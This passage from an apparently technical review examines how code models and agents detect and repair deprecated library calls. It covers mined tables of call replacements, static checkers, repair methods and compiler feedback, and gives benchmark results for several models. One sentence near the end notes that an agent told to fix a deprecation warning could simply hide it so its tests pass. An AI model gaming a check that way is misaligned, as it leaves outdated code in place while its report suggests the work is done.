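t.lstsq(B, A)       # torch.lstsq, the old call
lstsq(A, B)         # torch.linalg.lstsq, the replacement
rows.append(row)    # fine for a list, removed for a pandas table
```

The import lines identify which functions the first two calls refer to. Wang and colleagues' script used these lines to expand each short name into its full name, a step called alias resolution. A tool that checks a single completed line therefore also needs the file's import lines.

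Whether the last call is outdated depends on what `rows` is. Python lists have an `append` method, but pandas removed `append` from its tables in version 2.0. To determine an object's type, the script looked for the line that created it, such as `rows = pandas.DataFrame(...)`. This doesn't work inside a function that begins with `def add(rows, row):`, because `rows` is passed in from elsewhere and Python doesn't require programmers to declare its type. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their script may have missed some calls as a result.

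The table also needs version numbers, or the tool will flag `torch.lstsq` in a project on PyTorch 1.7, which has no replacement for it. Some programs need both the deprecated call and its replacement. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud et al., 2026) points out that Android developers commonly check the system's version, then use the new call on recent versions and the deprecated one on older versions. A tool that replaced every deprecated call would break such an app on older phones.

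### Building the table from other people's upgrades

Wang and colleagues spent about three working days reading documentation and change logs to collect pairs for eight libraries. Gao, Sun and Sun automated this work in *BRIDGE* (2026) by examining what programmers changed when they upgraded a library. Their software, Bridge, searches an archive of 234 million repositories for commits that change both a library's pinned version and the program's code.

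Bridge then compares the code before and after the commit. If one call to the library disappears from a function and another appears in it, they may be a pair. For Python, Bridge scores each possible pair with

score = 0.5 × name similarity + 0.5 × argument similarity.

Suppose a programmer replaced `torch.lstsq(B, A)` with `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. The last part of the name is the same, so the name similarity is 1. The reversed arguments give an argument similarity of 0.5. The score is therefore 0.75, above the cutoff of 0.35.

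Finally, Bridge downloads both releases of the library. It keeps the pair if the old call exists in the old release, the new call exists in the new release, and the new release has either removed the old call or describes it as deprecated.

To test Bridge, Gao and colleagues checked 609 sets of changed Python calls by hand and found 242 real replacements. Bridge found 155 of them (64%) and reported 17 false ones, so 90% of its results were correct. For Java, where programmers declare types, it found 89% of the replacements with similar precision.

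Bridge missed 87 Python replacements, most of them because of its final check. In 51 cases, it could not find one of the calls in the library's package, usually because there was no package in the format it reads. In another 14, it did not recognize the deprecation notice. For example, PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files, warns about some uses of `yaml.load` through a helper function elsewhere in its code. Without the final check, Bridge would have found 91% of the replacements, but fewer than half of its results would have been correct.

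Bridge collected 4,456 Python pairs from 999 libraries across the whole archive, about 30 times as many as Wang and colleagues had. The table still has large gaps. Bridge ignores calls that keep their name but change their parameters, so it would miss the change from `interpolation` to `method` in `np.percentile`. The archive dates from May 2024, so it doesn't cover later releases such as pandas 3.0. Only one example supports each of 37% of the Python pairs.

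Models often fail to name the right replacement for an outdated call. Gao and colleagues asked four models for the replacement, giving them the library, the old and new version numbers, and the old call. GPT-5.4 did best on Python, naming the right replacement 42.5% of the time, or 44.4% when it also saw how a program used the call. Without that context, accuracy across models ranged from 74% to 79% for replacements with more than 100 examples in the archive, and from 24% to 37% for those with one.

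The models would probably do better in practice, because they were tested without documentation and with their optional reasoning turned off, and only the replacement that most projects had chosen counted as correct. Even so, a table is most useful for rarely used functions, where the models did worst.

### Linters, type checkers and warnings

Linters and type checkers examine code without running it. A linter applies rules, which can include a table of outdated calls. A type checker compares each call with the functions and parameters that the library declares, so it can report a call to a removed function even if nobody has listed that function as outdated. It reports a call to a deprecated function only if the maintainers have marked the function as deprecated, and Python has had a standard marker for this since version 3.13.

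Deprecation warnings appear only when a program runs. By default, Python also hides the standard `DeprecationWarning` unless the call is in the file that the user started directly, so an old call elsewhere in the project may print nothing. Testing tools such as pytest show these warnings, and a team can make Python treat them as errors. But libraries use different kinds of warnings. PyTorch's notice about `torch.lstsq` was a general `UserWarning`, so a program that treated only `DeprecationWarning` as an error would have kept running.

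The table below assumes that the type checker has the declarations for the right release and that the program reaches the line in question.

| Outdated code | Linter | Type checker | Running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `np.trapz` on NumPy 2.4 (removed) | if a rule lists it | reports it | stops with an error |
| `interpolation` in `np.percentile` on NumPy 2.4 (removed parameter) | if a rule lists it | reports it | stops with an error |
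| `np.fix` on NumPy 2.5 (deprecated) | if a rule lists it | if the maintainers marked it | warning, possibly hidden |
| Converting dates to whole numbers on pandas 3 (changed default) | rarely | no | wrong number, no message |
| `Optional[int]` (superseded idiom) | if a style rule lists it | no | no message |

Almost no check catches the change in pandas dates. A linter could flag every conversion of a date to an integer, but many of those conversions are correct, and the code often doesn't show which unit the programmer expected.

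### Replacing the call or rewriting the line

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to repair a completion that contains a deprecated call. Suppose the model has written this line:

```python
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]
```

The first method, ReplaceAPI, deletes the old call and everything after it, inserts the replacement, and lets the model finish the line.

```python
X = torch.linalg.lstsq      # the model continues from here
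```

The model might add `(A, B).solution`, which is correct, or `(B, A).solution`, which has the arguments in the wrong order.

The second method, InsertPrompt, has the model write the whole line again. It first adds a comment containing the original completion, the deprecated call and the replacement, for example:

```python
# X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]
# torch.lstsq is deprecated. Use torch.linalg.lstsq instead.
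```

The test used functions in which the model had written a deprecated call where the programmer had written its replacement. A call counted as fixed if the new line called the replacement. The new line counted as an exact match if it also matched the programmer's line, ignoring the names of the variables that store the result.

| Model | ReplaceAPI, fixed | ReplaceAPI, exact match | InsertPrompt, fixed | InsertPrompt, exact match |
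|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million weights | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 97.2% | 20.5% |

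CodeLlama had written the deprecated call in 562 of these functions. ReplaceAPI fixed about 559 of them by this definition, but only about 270 of the new lines matched what the programmer wrote.

ReplaceAPI's high fixed rates are expected, since the method inserts the replacement itself. It fails mainly when the tokens the model generates next break the call. In one case, the method inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, and the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, which changed the function name.

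Exact matches are much rarer because the model also has to get the rest of the line right. Wang and colleagues found that many lines had the wrong arguments, especially when the replacement took many.

ReplaceAPI also can't change anything to the left of the call. PyTorch's documentation for the old function includes the line `X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)`, which has two names on the left because the function returns two values. The new function returns four, so `X, _ = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` fails even though its arguments are in the right order. InsertPrompt can rewrite the left side, but it had fewer exact matches than ReplaceAPI for all six models tested with both.

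Some of the lines that did not match were probably also correct. For example, `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)[0]` gives the same solution as `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`. The share of repairs that work is therefore likely between the exact-match rate and the fixed rate, but Wang and colleagues did not run the code to check.

InsertPrompt's fixed rate depends heavily on whether the model follows the comment. The smallest CodeGen model mostly did not follow it, whereas the DeepSeek-Coder version had been trained to follow instructions and did well for its size. Current models would presumably do much better, since even the small models that Ashik and colleagues tested usually used a replacement when the prompt documented it. ReplaceAPI requires control over how the model generates its tokens, so Wang and colleagues could not use it with GPT-3.5.

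Neither method edits the lines after the call, so changing the call will break a program that later reads the residuals from the last rows of `X`, as `torch.lstsq` allowed. Wang and colleagues also suggest only alerting the developer, which seems safer when a tool can't test its repair.

### Compiler feedback during generation

A compiler can check much more than the name of a call. When Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave models the Rust compiler's errors after each finished program, far more of the programs compiled and passed their tests. Their main proposal, generative compilation, runs the compiler while the model is still writing.

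Compilers normally reject unfinished programs, so the software closes any open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If a function takes three arguments and the model has written only one, the software adds two placeholders so the compiler can check the first argument. The software also ignores errors that later code might resolve, such as a call to a function the model hasn't written yet. If a real error remains, the software stops the model, gives it the unfinished program and the error, and has it start again.

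The test used 30 tasks based on popular Rust packages whose public functions had changed in the previous six months. Each model attempted every task twice. With feedback after completion, a model could make up to 15 corrections. With early feedback, it could make up to 10 of those 15 before finishing the program.

| Model | Did not compile, feedback afterward | Did not compile, early feedback | Passed tests, feedback afterward | Passed tests, early feedback |
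|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.3% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.7% | 13.3% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13.3% | 3.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 21.7% | 15.0% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 43.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Compiler feedback helped the strongest models, but its timing made little difference to them. Of Claude Opus 4.8's 60 programs, 26 passed the tests without feedback, 51 with feedback afterward and 52 with early feedback. GLM 5.2 gained the most from getting feedback early rather than afterward, rising from 32 to 43, while the smallest Qwen model fell from 29 to 25. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues note that weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning.

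Early feedback also saves time because the model doesn't finish a program that can't compile. Across these tasks and a second set that translated C programs into Rust, feedback after completion added 233 seconds per task on average, compared with 135 seconds for early feedback.

The errors the software caught early were typical of changed functions. In the tasks with updated packages, 37% were values of the wrong type and 18% were calls with the wrong number of arguments. But Rust's compiler normally gives only a warning for a deprecated function, so a program that uses one still compiles. Programs that compile can also behave incorrectly. With early feedback, all 60 of Opus's programs compiled, but 8 failed their tests.

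### Repairs with migration notes

An error message shows that a call has failed, and a library's migration notes may explain what to write instead. In their study of Qiskit, the quantum programming library, Rasyidi and Faiz selected programs that passed on the version named in the prompt but failed on a newer one. They gave the model each failing program, its error message, a summary of the relevant library changes and the original task. The model had one attempt to repair the program, which they then ran on the newer version.

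The success rates of the 16 models tested under the same conditions ranged from 19% to 59%. The last row adds up the results for all 16.

| Model | All repairs | Repairs for version 1.3 | Repairs for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 26 of 44 (59%) | 7 of 24 | 19 of 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 25 of 51 (49%) | 10 of 30 | 15 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 of 65 (31%) | 6 of 51 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 of 97 (28%) | 1 of 71 | 26 of 26 |
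| Llama 3.3 | 15 of 78 (19%) | 0 of 47 | 15 of 31 |
| All 16 models | 294 of 850 (35%) | 80 of 576 (14%) | 214 of 274 (78%) |

The overall rates are a poor way to compare the models because each one repaired its own programs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every attempt for version 2.0 but ranks well below Kimi K2 overall, largely because a higher share of its attempts were for version 1.3.

Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that version 2.0 is easier because it completed removals that earlier releases had announced, so the notes can list clear replacements. In version 1.3, old and new ways of doing the same thing coexisted. Their explanation is plausible, but the scoring problem discussed earlier may matter more. If version 1.3 printed deprecation warnings even for ordinary code, some of these programs failed even though they contained nothing for a model to repair.

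The results for version 2.0 are more informative. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemma 4 repaired all 68 of their programs for that version on the first attempt. But the study did not test repairs without the notes, so the models might have done nearly as well with only the error message. Its tests also often didn't check the quantum circuit itself, so some repaired programs may still be wrong.

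### What running the code tells an agent

A coding agent can repeat this process, running the program after each change until the error disappears. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three kinds of feedback from such runs: compiler errors, test results, and crash reports from fuzzers (programs that try many unusual inputs). Test results are the most common, while crash reports have the advantage of including an input that makes the program fail.

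Running the code is most useful when a call or parameter no longer exists. If an agent uses `np.trapz` on NumPy 2.4, the error shows the line and the missing name, and the agent can look up the replacement. Error messages of this kind also raised models' success rates in GitChameleon 2.0.

Some systems have a model predict the result instead of running the program. *Code as Agent Harness* cites one that predicted test results with over 98% precision and recall on a set of basic Python problems. This is unlikely to work as well for recent API changes. A model whose training data doesn't cover NumPy's removal of `np.trapz` will predict that the call works.

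Running the code gives an agent little or no sign that a call is outdated if the call still works. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, about 38% of one model's working programs used deprecated calls when the task was to move code to another version. An agent that stopped as soon as its tests passed would have accepted all of those programs. The share would be lower in everyday work, because the researchers chose these tasks for their deprecated calls.

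Treating deprecation warnings as errors would give the agent a failure to fix. This works best if the setting covers only the project's own files, since an up-to-date program can trigger warnings inside a library that its developers don't control. The agent also needs to be told to replace the call, because hiding the warning would make the tests pass too. If a project will stay on its pinned version, replacing the call may not be worthwhile.

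A team that plans to upgrade can have the agent also run the same tests on the newer release. A call to `torch.lstsq` that works on PyTorch 1.12 will fail on 1.13. Comparing the program's output on the two releases can also reveal changes that cause no error. For example, the date conversion described earlier gives a number about 1,000 times smaller on pandas 3 than on pandas 2, a difference that is easy to spot even without a test for it.
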